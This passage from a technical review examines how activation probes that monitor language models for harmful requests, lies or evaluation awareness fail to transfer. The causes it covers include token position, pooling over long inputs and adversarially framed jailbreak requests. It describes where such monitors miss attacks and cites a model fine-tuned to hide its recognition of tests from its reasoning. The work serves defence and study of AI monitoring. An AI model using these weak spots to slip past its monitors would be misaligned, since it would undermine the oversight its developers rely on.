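| Gap turned by 30° | 0.92 → 0.89 | 84% → 81% | 16% → 19% | 0.92 |
| All scores lowered by 2 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 84% → 16% | 16% → 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Cue reversed | 0.94 → 0.17 | 87% → 25% | 13% → 75% | 0.94 |

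Retraining restores the full AUROC every time, so its success doesn't show what had gone wrong. After the cue reverses, the retrained direction is (1, −2), which again relies mostly on rudeness and would fail if users' manners changed back.

A low AUROC from the frozen probe also can't distinguish a reversed cue from a reversed encoding of harm, since both make wᵀΔ negative. In this example, training one probe on both settings together can distinguish the two cases. If the cue reversed, the rudeness gap averages out and the pooled probe learns the direction (1, 0), which gives an AUROC of 0.76 in each setting. If the model reversed the whole gap from Δ to −Δ, no linear probe could rank requests better than chance in both settings.

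### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine treats all numbers in an activation alike. But some of those numbers vary much more than others, and a weight of a given size changes the probe's scores more when the number it multiplies varies more.

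Suppose the first number has a standard deviation of 1, the second has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have a cosine of −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But the second number typically shifts each probe's score by only about 0.05, so the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.995 and would rank almost every pair of requests in the same order.

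Cosine similarity can also overstate how closely two probes' scores agree. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.3) have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but if the two input features are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, the correlation between the probes' scores is only 0.32.

Real activations are more like the first example. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated that the 8,192-number activations they studied varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. A probe's weights in the thousands of remaining dimensions are largely noise from the training sample. This noise differs between probes trained on different data, which pulls their cosine towards zero even if they agree along the dimensions where the activations vary.

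This bears on a dispute about whether language models have a general representation of truth. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered correctly, using seven question sets, from trivia to arithmetic. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5, and many probes performed badly on other question sets. Azizian and colleagues concluded that each kind of task has its own truth direction. But cosine accounted for only 35% of the variation in how much AUROC probes lost when transferred, and Ying and colleagues blame the cosine measure for that weak relationship.

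The criticism undermines the geometric part of the argument, but not the transfer failures, which Azizian and colleagues measured directly. They also found that probes trained to use as few numbers as possible relied on almost entirely different numbers for different tasks. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because when several numbers carry the same information, such a probe needs only one of them, and which one it uses can depend on small chance differences in the training data.

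### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by how the target activations vary. For a frozen probe with weights u and a probe v trained on the target, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣ_tot v / √(uᵀΣ_tot u · vᵀΣ_tot v)

Here Σ_tot is the covariance matrix of the target activations, pooled across both classes. Since uᵀΣ_tot v is the covariance of the two probes' scores, the whole expression is the correlation between those scores on the target data. For the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5), this correlation is 0.995.

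They trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements and several kinds of lies, using Llama-3.3-70B, and tested each probe on the other datasets. A linear fit on Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine. Two pairs of datasets both had ordinary cosines near zero, but their AUROCs were 0.99 and 0.60. Part of the difference in R² arises because ordinary cosine has a curved relationship with AUROC. Squared rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the pairs, were closer, at 0.95 for Mahalanobis cosine and 0.75 for ordinary cosine.

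Simulations gave the same result. Ying and colleagues generated data with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, most of which barely varied, and built target probes at various angles to a source probe. They used five distributions, including some with heavy or lopsided tails. R² was between 0.957 and 0.999 for the Mahalanobis cosine and between 0.012 and 0.553 for the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes* extends the test to three models, several layers and 24 datasets, including some on gender and general language tasks. R² stayed above 0.93 throughout, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for ordinary cosine. When Ying and colleagues ignored the correlations between numbers and kept only each number's variance, R² on the general language tasks fell from 0.936 to 0.002. Standardizing each number before comparing two probes, a common precaution, therefore doesn't solve the problem.

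The paper also proves why the relationship is so nearly straight. If the target probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are practically the labels, and the Mahalanobis cosine becomes the correlation between the frozen probe's scores and the labels. With equally large classes, that correlation is d′/√(4 + d′²). The AUROC also depends only on d′, and the two curves flatten at similar rates:

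| Separation d′ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

This makes the R² of 0.98 less remarkable. In the experiments of Ying and colleagues, the classes were more than 20 standard deviations apart along the best direction in every dataset, but this distance was measured on the examples used to train the target probe. With thousands of numbers per activation and often only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, a linear probe can fit its training labels almost perfectly, so much of the distance is probably due to overfitting. The AUROC was measured on separate examples, so the agreement is real, but it is close to an agreement between two measurements of how well the frozen probe's scores match the target labels.

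The relationship weakens when its conditions aren't met. R² fell to 0.79 with a difference-of-means probe as the target reference, because that direction is often far from the best one. Using the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance gave 0.83. In simulations, R² was 0.84 when the share of positive examples varied from a half down to 0.4%, and 0.67 when the classes were poorly separated. For a monitor of rare harms, it would make sense to compute the covariance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

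Training v requires labelled target data, so we can use the Mahalanobis cosine to explain why a probe transferred but not to predict whether it will. Anyone with those labels can compute the frozen probe's AUROC directly. The AUROC formula also requires labels, because unlabelled target activations are enough to estimate Σ_tot but not Δ.

Ying and colleagues suggest that future work might find v with an unsupervised method, without labels. With the reversed cue, such a method might well recover the direction (1, −2) from the target activations, but it would still need a rule for choosing which end means "harmful". Choosing the end that agrees with the frozen probe would be wrong here and would make the Mahalanobis cosine positive, even though the probe's AUROC is 0.17.

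## From one token position to another

Activations differ from token to token, so a probe's inputs can have a new distribution even when the model and the text stay the same. Some of these differences don't affect the concept direction. For example, every activation includes its token's starting vector, so a probe's scores may be higher at full stops than at nouns, and a separate threshold for each position would correct for that. But the model can also encode a concept along different directions at different tokens, and then changing the threshold isn't enough.

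### Why the direction changes

A language model uses the activation at each token to predict the next one, and different tokens call for different information. Halfway through a user's message, a chat model is predicting the user's next word, and information about refusing helps little. The message is followed by template tokens, fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. At the last of these, the model predicts the first word of its reply, which depends heavily on whether it will refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses this to estimate the chance of a refusal without generating a reply, by adding up the probabilities of next tokens that usually begin refusals, such as "I".

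Later tokens also gather information from earlier ones. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this process within single words. They split words that Llama 2 7B normally handles as one token, so that "poor" became "po" and "or", and "error" became "err" and "or". The vector at "or" starts out the same in both cases. In the model's second layer, attention brings in information about the preceding piece, and the feed-forward part combines it with what is already there. Copying the attention output at "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error" moved the activation near the end of the network towards that of "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap on average.

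If context changes the direction, a probe should transfer well at layers where the token's representation contains little context. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a probe for whether the model had reassembled a split word. They fitted a difference-of-means direction on isolated words, using only the clearest successes and failures. At the third layer, this direction reached an AUROC of 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on new words inside Wikipedia sentences. A direction fitted on the sentences reached 0.97. Across twelve models, moving from isolated words to sentences changed the AUROC by at most 0.04.

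In deeper layers, the signal was still present in sentences, but the isolated-word direction captured much less of it than a direction fitted on sentences. A monitor for harm can't avoid this problem by reading the third layer. Whether the model has reassembled a word depends mostly on neighbouring tokens, but the harm in a request often depends on words far apart, which the model has to combine first.

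### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting either the harm or the coming refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that which one it detects depends on the token. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction, but Zhao and colleagues had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens are missing, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens.

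To separate harm from refusal, they used the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. They first located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted, and then checked which cluster each kind of mistake was closer to. At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests were closer to the harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last template token, the reverse was true. So the activations were grouped by harm at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the template.

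Harm probes are often trained at the last template token because it is the last token of the prompt. If the model refuses every harmful training request and accepts every harmless one, the labels for harm and refusal are identical, and the probe can reach a high source AUROC by detecting refusal alone. It can then miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, for which a monitor is most valuable, because they look like harmless requests at this token. For the same reason, a harm probe can do badly when moved from the instruction to the template tokens, even though the model still encodes harm as before.

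Zhao and colleagues supported this distinction with a steering experiment, in which they added one direction or the other to the model's activations. They appended a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This shows that the directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because "No" is also a way of refusing. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model more likely to output such words.

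Unlike the last template token, the last token of the instruction varies between prompts. It can be a full stop, a question mark or any word, and the activation there reflects which token it is. If harmful training prompts tend to end in a noun and harmless ones in a question mark, a probe can learn that difference instead of harmfulness. A developer can reduce this risk by giving all the training prompts the same ending. *COSMIC* (2025) instead looks for refusal directions at the template tokens, on the grounds that activations there contain less of the request's content and more of the model's preparation for its first word.

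### From the prompt to the reply

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended the comparison to the model's reply. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute a difference of means at each of the two prompt positions, which gave a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at a template token. For the reply, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens. The reply's harmfulness direction runs from harmless replies to harmful ones, and its refusal direction runs from harmful replies to refusals. They got the harmful replies by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations.

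In Llama-3.1-8B, the four directions all lay close to a single axis at layer 12. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from prompt and reply were still aligned, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal were nearly perpendicular. A developer who fits a harm probe at layer 12 of this model therefore can't rely on the choice of token position to prevent the probe from also detecting refusal.

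In Qwen-2.5-7B, by contrast, the harmfulness directions in prompt and reply had a cosine of only 0.31 at layer 27, and the refusal directions 0.30, which means angles of about 72°. The harmfulness direction in the reply was closer to the refusal direction in the reply, with a cosine of 0.69, than to the harmfulness direction in the prompt. At layer 12, the prompt and reply directions matched even less, with cosines of 0.19 for harmfulness and 0.10 for refusal.

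These angles don't measure how badly a frozen probe would do. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions were 73° apart, yet each still ranked requests well under the other's reading rule. Ordinary cosines can also be low because of dimensions in which activations hardly vary. Chua and colleagues' two prompt-side directions come from the same prompts and differ only in the token, but their reply-side directions compare different kinds of text, so some of the difference between the prompt-side and reply-side directions may come from the choice of examples rather than the position. Still, the results for Qwen are reason enough to test a prompt probe on labelled replies before using it to monitor them.

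### When the lie comes earlier

Many probes use only the activation at the last token of a text, on the assumption that it summarizes everything before it. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested how far back such a summary reaches. They turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, some of them negated, into short chats in three formats. Each chat ended with the assistant telling the truth or a lie. They also made longer versions, in which the conversation continued after the statement, and versions of both lengths with a fixed closing phrase. They ran the resulting twelve datasets through two chat models with eight billion parameters each.

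A linear probe trained on the plain statements transferred well to the short chats but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on the short chats instead didn't help, so the failure wasn't due to the change from plain statements to dialogue. A more elaborate truth probe from earlier work failed in the same way. Each test used one topic held out of the training data, so the good results on short chats don't come from memorized facts.

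The most likely explanation is that, at the last token of a longer chat that has moved on to small talk, the model needs little information about an earlier claim to predict what comes next. The closing phrase makes that information relevant again by raising the question of whether the conversation contains truths or lies. Transfer from short to long chats improved greatly in every format when both the training and the test chats ended with this phrase. The phrase doesn't indicate whether the statement was true, so the model must have drawn that information from earlier tokens.

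Part of the gain comes simply from ending all the chats in the same words. A control phrase with an instruction to count the letters in the conversation also improved transfer, though by less, even though it gives the model no reason to think about truth. The shared ending removes some of the variation that comes from reading different final tokens, much as the fixed template tokens do for refusal. The closing phrase also made transfer between some of the short formats slightly worse.

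An operator could use such a phrase without showing it to the user. Activations never depend on later tokens, so the monitor can add the phrase to a copy of the conversation, reuse the existing activations and compute only those for the phrase. Setting the threshold is still difficult. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtracted the average activation of each format and topic before training and testing, because they wanted to study only the direction. They point out that the probe therefore can't score a single new conversation until someone has found the right average or offset for its format. Good transfer in this experiment is evidence that short formats share the truth direction, but it doesn't show that a frozen probe would work with its old threshold.

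### Before and during reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives a monitor hundreds or thousands more tokens to read. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found that probes for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, did not improve as the reasoning went on. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its final answer whenever it recognized a test, and to keep any mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then measured how well ten probes fitted on the original model predicted the sign from activations at earlier tokens.

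The table gives results for the probe that did best just before the reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues computed the probe's direction as the difference of means between sentences in the original model's reasoning that mentioned being tested and sentences that didn't. WildChat, one of the four test sets, is a collection of real user conversations.

| Where the probe reads | Median AUROC over four test sets | AUROC on WildChat | Median for neutral directions, 95th percentile |
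|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | 0.508 | 0.499 | 0.645 |
| Last token before the reasoning | 0.661 | 0.794 | 0.692 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.609 | 0.640 | 0.662 |
| A quarter of the way through | 0.516 | 0.506 | 0.551 |
| Halfway | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.559 |
| Three quarters | 0.491 | 0.542 | 0.549 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.575 | 0.677 | 0.561 |

On WildChat, moving from the end of the user's message to the end of the template raised the probe's AUROC from chance to 0.794, although the template adds no information about the conversation. A quarter of the way into the reasoning, the probe was back at chance. Position had a large effect here, but the overall evidence is thin. The researchers also tested 12 neutral directions unrelated to evaluations as a control, and the best of these had higher medians than the probe at every position but the last. On two of the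 four test sets, the probe was no better than chance even just before the reasoning. On a third, BBH, it reached 0.850, but there the first word of the prompt alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

The comparison also changes the layer. Donnelly and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each position, so they used layer 51 just before the reasoning and layer 25 at its start. They fitted all ten probes on the original model and applied them to a fine-tuned version, whose training had specifically removed talk of tests from the reasoning. That training may be why a direction derived from reasoning tokens worked better before the reasoning than during it. Retraining a probe on the fine-tuned model would show whether the signal had faded during the reasoning or only changed direction.

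### Pooling over a long input

Reading every token avoids picking a position, but the scores still have to be combined into a single number. The choice of pooling rule makes little difference for short prompts, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it matters a great deal when a harmful request sits inside a very long input. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, apart from 41 conversations with several turns. For the long tests, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

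The simplest rule averages the scores of all n tokens:

f = (1/n) · Σ w·x_j

Here x_j is the activation at token j. Suppose each token in a 50-token harmful passage scores 5 and every other token scores −1. The average score is 2 in a prompt of 100 tokens and −0.9997 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens. A harmless prompt averages −1, so the long harmful prompt still scores higher, but ordinary differences between codebases will be larger than this gap.

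An attention probe gives each token a weight that depends on its activation. Kramár and colleagues first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns x_j into a shorter vector y_j, so these probes are no longer strictly linear. A head, which is a pair of learned vectors q and v, then computes

f = Σ e^(q·y_j) · (v·y_j) / Σ e^(q·y_j)

The vector q determines how much a token counts, and v determines its score. The probe adds up the results of several heads. Softmax weighting helps with moderately long inputs, but the weights sum to 1, so harmless tokens can still outweigh harmful ones if there are enough of them. In the example, suppose q·y_j is higher by 8 in the harmful passage, so each of its tokens counts about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary one. In the short prompt, the passage gets almost all of the weight and the score is close to 5. In the long prompt, it gets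 14% of the weight and the score is about −0.15.

Taking a maximum removes the dilution. The MultiMax probe lets each head h pick its highest-scoring token and adds up the results:

f = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Adding harmless text can raise this score but never lower it, so every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had an independent chance of one in 100,000 of crossing the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost always. Real scores at neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the false-alarm rate still rises with prompt length, but less steeply.

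Rolling windows are a compromise. The probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

r_t = Σ α_j · (v·y_j) / Σ α_j, with both sums running from j = t − 9 to t

f = max_t r_t

The weight α_j is the same softmax weight as before. A harmful passage of 50 tokens fills several whole windows, so it scores 5 however long the prompt is. A single harmless token that scores 5 shares its window with nine other tokens, so with equal weights the window scores only −0.4.

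The table compares error rates on short and long prompts. "Missed" is the share of attacks that the probe failed to flag, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless prompts that it flagged. The table also includes a linear probe with a moving average. This probe scores each token with a direction trained on averages, smooths the scores by weighting the newest token's score and the running value equally, and takes the maximum smoothed score.

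| Probe | Missed, short | Missed, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Attention with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
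| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

On short prompts, the probes differ by a few percentage points. On long prompts, the linear probe that uses a mean misses nearly every attack, while the probe that uses rolling windows misses 3% of attacks and rarely raises a false alarm.

In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts and missed 88% of the long attacks. This is dilution, which they mention as a reason for using a maximum. However, they also write that softmax attention "suffers from overtriggering on long contexts", meaning that it flags too many harmless inputs. This could happen if one odd token in a long text attracted most of the weight, but in their results the false alarms appear when an attention-trained probe is run with the MultiMax rule. Its false alarm rate is then 44%, compared with 7.8% for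 a probe trained with MultiMax from the start. Using different pooling rules for training and scoring is itself a change between source and target, because training on weighted averages doesn't require the highest single-token score to stay low on harmless text.

The thresholds also contribute to these failures. Kramár and colleagues set them on short prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary harmless traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and then used the same thresholds on long prompts. A threshold chosen on long prompts might catch more of the attacks that the mean and attention probes missed. But it would have to vary with prompt length, because the same passage scores differently in a prompt of 10,000 tokens than in one of 900,000. Rolling windows make a passage's score depend much less on the length of the surrounding text, which is their main advantage for a monitor with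 one fixed threshold.

They don't solve every problem of position. When an attacker built up to a harmful request over several turns, the rolling-window probe missed 26% of attacks, compared with 63% for the linear mean. The linear moving average missed only 5%, but it flagged 75% of the harmless conversations about security. The MultiMax rule is also sensitive to details of the probe. With 20 heads instead of the default ten, its false-alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose to 82%.

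Training on long inputs is the direct solution, and it gave attention probes about the same error rates as rolling-window probes trained without long inputs. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory. A developer who leaves long inputs out of training should still test on some when choosing the pooling rule. Plain attention did slightly better than rolling windows on public datasets where the test examples resembled the training examples, so a comparison on short prompts alone could easily favour plain attention, even though it misses 88% of long attacks.

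## From direct requests to adversarially framed ones

Someone may make a harmful request directly, or place the same request inside a longer text meant to make the model comply. A probe trained on direct requests should work on both if it detects harm. If it instead detects the wording typical of harmful requests, it may miss the framed request and flag harmless requests that share that wording.

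### Harm or its usual wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, to separate harmful requests from ordinary instructions. The harmful requests came from one of two public collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the ordinary instructions came from a third, Alpaca. Every probe was at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but the probes did much worse on new collections.

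| New collection | Contents | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | ordinary instructions | 79–95% | 4–21 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 0–31% | 69–99 |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 0–43% | 56–99 |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 15 to 99 points, although many of those on Dolly were smaller. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts harmless, including harmful ones, and one probe missed every request in HarmBench. Accuracy at a single threshold doesn't show whether the probes also failed to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The probes could plausibly have learned to flag questions, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. Such a probe would do well on the training collections but miss nearly all of AdvBench, which is also mostly commands.

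Further tests by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the probes respond to wording. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous terms in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. After GPT-4o rephrased some of these prompts, the probes flagged only 0% to 17% of the rephrased versions. The probes also responded to vocabulary, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain alarming words.

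The rephrasing test is the most convincing of these because the content stayed harmless and only the phrasing changed. But it mainly reveals a weakness of the training data. No harmless training prompt was phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged the probe from using phrasing. Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this knowledge. But they asked only about plain requests and ordinary instructions, which are easy to tell apart by wording alone.

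Llorente-Saguer got far better transfer between collections. Harm directions fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca ranked harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench above harmless prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across twelve small models. This doesn't contradict the recall figures of Wang and colleagues, because a direction can rank prompts well even if its threshold is useless, and the two studies used different training collections. Llorente-Saguer also removed a shortcut before fitting the directions. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does, so the final punctuation mark alone separates the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. All the harmful requests in these tests were direct.

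### Text-only baselines

A simple check for such shortcuts is to train a second classifier on the text alone and test it on the same prompts as the probe. Wang and colleagues did this with counts of words and short word sequences. On familiar collections, the text-only classifier's accuracy was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%.

The usual version, which Tsatsos also used for distilled models, turns each prompt into a list with one number per word in the vocabulary. In its simplest form, that number is

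(times the word occurs in the prompt) × log(N/n)

where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every prompt gets log 1 = 0, and rare words count for more. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, just as it learns one weight per number in an activation. Short sequences of characters can replace the words, which also picks up punctuation and word endings.

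If this word-count baseline does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the probe detects anything beyond word choice. The probe may still not rely on word choice, because two classifiers can be equally accurate for different reasons. If the probe does better, the model's activations contain useful information that word counts lack, but that information might be about word order or style rather than harm.

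The word-count baseline works better for some concepts than others. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), it reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. For sentiment, which can depend on how words combine ("not bad" is praise), it reached 0.83, while an activation-based method reached 0.97. Comparing a probe with this baseline is therefore more important for harmful requests than for sentiment.

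The baseline is most informative when wording is a less useful cue in the test prompts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) paired harmful requests with legitimate ones on the same topic and in a similar form. For example, one request might ask for help analysing a malicious program during an authorised investigation, and the other for help adapting it for an attack. Schwarz fitted difference-of-means probes on AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then applied them unchanged to 70 pairs.

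| Classifier | AUROC, AdvBench against harmless XSTest | AUROC, same-topic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Words and word pairs | 0.976 | 0.54 |
| Character sequences | 0.987 | 0.57 |

On the pairs, the text-only classifiers perform close to chance and the activation probes do not, so the probes detect more than vocabulary. The first column shows that word counts separate XSTest's harmless prompts from AdvBench almost perfectly, even though those prompts are full of alarming words. This is presumably because the two collections differ in style, so XSTest is a hard test only when the harmful requests also come from XSTest.

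The thresholds did worse than the ranking. Schwarz set them to catch about 95% of the harmful AdvBench requests. On the pairs, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Thresholds chosen on other pairs still gave an average error of 23% to 33%. In 83% to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner, which suggests that the probes respond to harm but that a dangerous topic raises both scores.

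Retraining on the pairs gave AUROCs of 0.98 or more in the three models that Schwarz tested. But text-only classifiers retrained in the same way reached 0.95, so the pairs contain shortcuts of their own, perhaps because a language model drafted them. A probe that Schwarz fitted on about 3,000 requests from outside the pairs, in 43 harmful and harmless categories, provides stronger evidence. This probe used a difference of means corrected for covariance and reached 0.95 to 0.97 on the pairs. Its training data, pooling rule and prompt format differed from those of the first probes, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Despite the high AUROCs, the old threshold flagged at least 13% of the harmless requests.

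### Leaving out whole collections

Researchers commonly pool many collections and test on a random share of the prompts, which hides these failures. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on a benchmark of 105,000 prompts from 18 collections, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary instructions and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes). With random splits, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one collection at a time and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap was 8.0 to 16.5 points. The Llama probe's recall on the left-out collections ranged from 43% on HarmBench to 91% on AdvBench.

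With random splits, a probe can score much better by recognizing which collection a prompt came from, because most collections are entirely malicious or entirely benign. A linear classifier identified the collection from the activation 89% of the time. This can explain only part of the gap, since a large gap remained on collections that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin then looked for the shortcuts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for a single concept. Fomin trained a classifier on these features, then retrained it with each collection left out in turn. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if leaving out one of the collections cut its weight by more than half or changed its sign. By this measure, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama and 44% in Gemma-3-27B.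 For Llama, the share ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off. But removing the shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Seven standard remedies, including reweighting and training the activations to hide their source, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect, but deleting the 16 that best identified the collection lowered accuracy more than any other remedy. The probe had evidently relied on some of those directions to detect attacks, which is the danger of invariance methods described earlier.

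### The same requests in adversarial framing

All these tests changed the requests along with the wording, but *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) kept the requests fixed. Its probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts in three models and read the activation at the last token of the prompt. Doda tested them on harmful requests from the SorryBench collection, first in plain form and then inside adversarial framings from a public set.

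| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests, framed | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

These framings change the style of a request in a fixed way. Domain adaptation assumes that the target domain doesn't change in response to the probe, so an opponent who adapts to the probe is a different problem. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved Gemini probes did little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

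Unlike the probes of Wang and colleagues, Doda's worked well on new datasets, catching at least 99% of plain AdvBench requests and 96% of plain HarmBench ones, so the drop in the table comes from the framing. A lower threshold would catch more of the framed requests, but it would also flag more harmless prompts, and the probes already flag a quarter to a third of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Doda next tested whether the probes were too small. Each probe first projects the activation onto 64 directions, so it can't use anything at right angles to them. Increasing this to 1,024 directions raised recall on framed requests from 72% to 78% in Llama, hardly changed it in Mistral and lowered it from 64% to 56% in OLMo3.

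To find out what the probes were missing, Doda subtracted the average activation of the harmless training prompts from that of the missed framed prompts. The share of this difference d that the probe can use is

E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the part of d that lies within the probe's 64 directions. The share was 3.5% in Llama, 2.4% in Mistral and 3.2% in OLMo3. For the difference between plain harmful and harmless training prompts, it was 9% to 13%. As a yardstick, a random direction among Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have a share of about 1.6%.

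The probes barely capture the difference between the missed prompts and harmless ones. But much of that difference must be the framing itself, including its length and style, which a good harm probe should ignore. The low share therefore doesn't establish that there is a harm signal the probe can't detect. Retraining a last-token probe on framed prompts, both harmful and harmless, would be a more direct test.

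### Scores before the last token

Doda also ran the same probes on every token of the missed prompts. Text matching located the original request inside the framing in 279 of the 696 misses across the three models. In all 279, the probe's score crossed the threshold somewhere within the request but was below it at the last token. The highest score within the request averaged 0.95 to 1.00, and the score at the last token averaged 0.12 to 0.17.

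A high score on some token is weak evidence of harm. The maximum score over all tokens flagged every framed prompt, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, the average maximum on XSTest was 0.998, the same as on the harmful requests inside the missed prompts. The high scores on those requests therefore don't establish that the probe recognized them and that the signal then faded. The probes were trained only on last tokens, and, as with the changes of position discussed earlier, their scores on other tokens may not mean the same thing.

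Doda therefore modelled the whole sequence of activations in the user's text. The method reduces each activation to 64 numbers and fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Each of these models assumes that every token is in one of two unobserved states, which determines what its activation tends to look like, and that the text moves between the states with certain probabilities. The score of a prompt with T tokens is

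s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful − log p_harmless]

where each p is the likelihood of the activation sequence under one of the two models. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores merely because of their length. With a threshold chosen on the plain training prompts, this method recovered 94% of the missed requests in Llama, 90% in Mistral and 95% in OLMo3. It flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts, fewer than the original probes.

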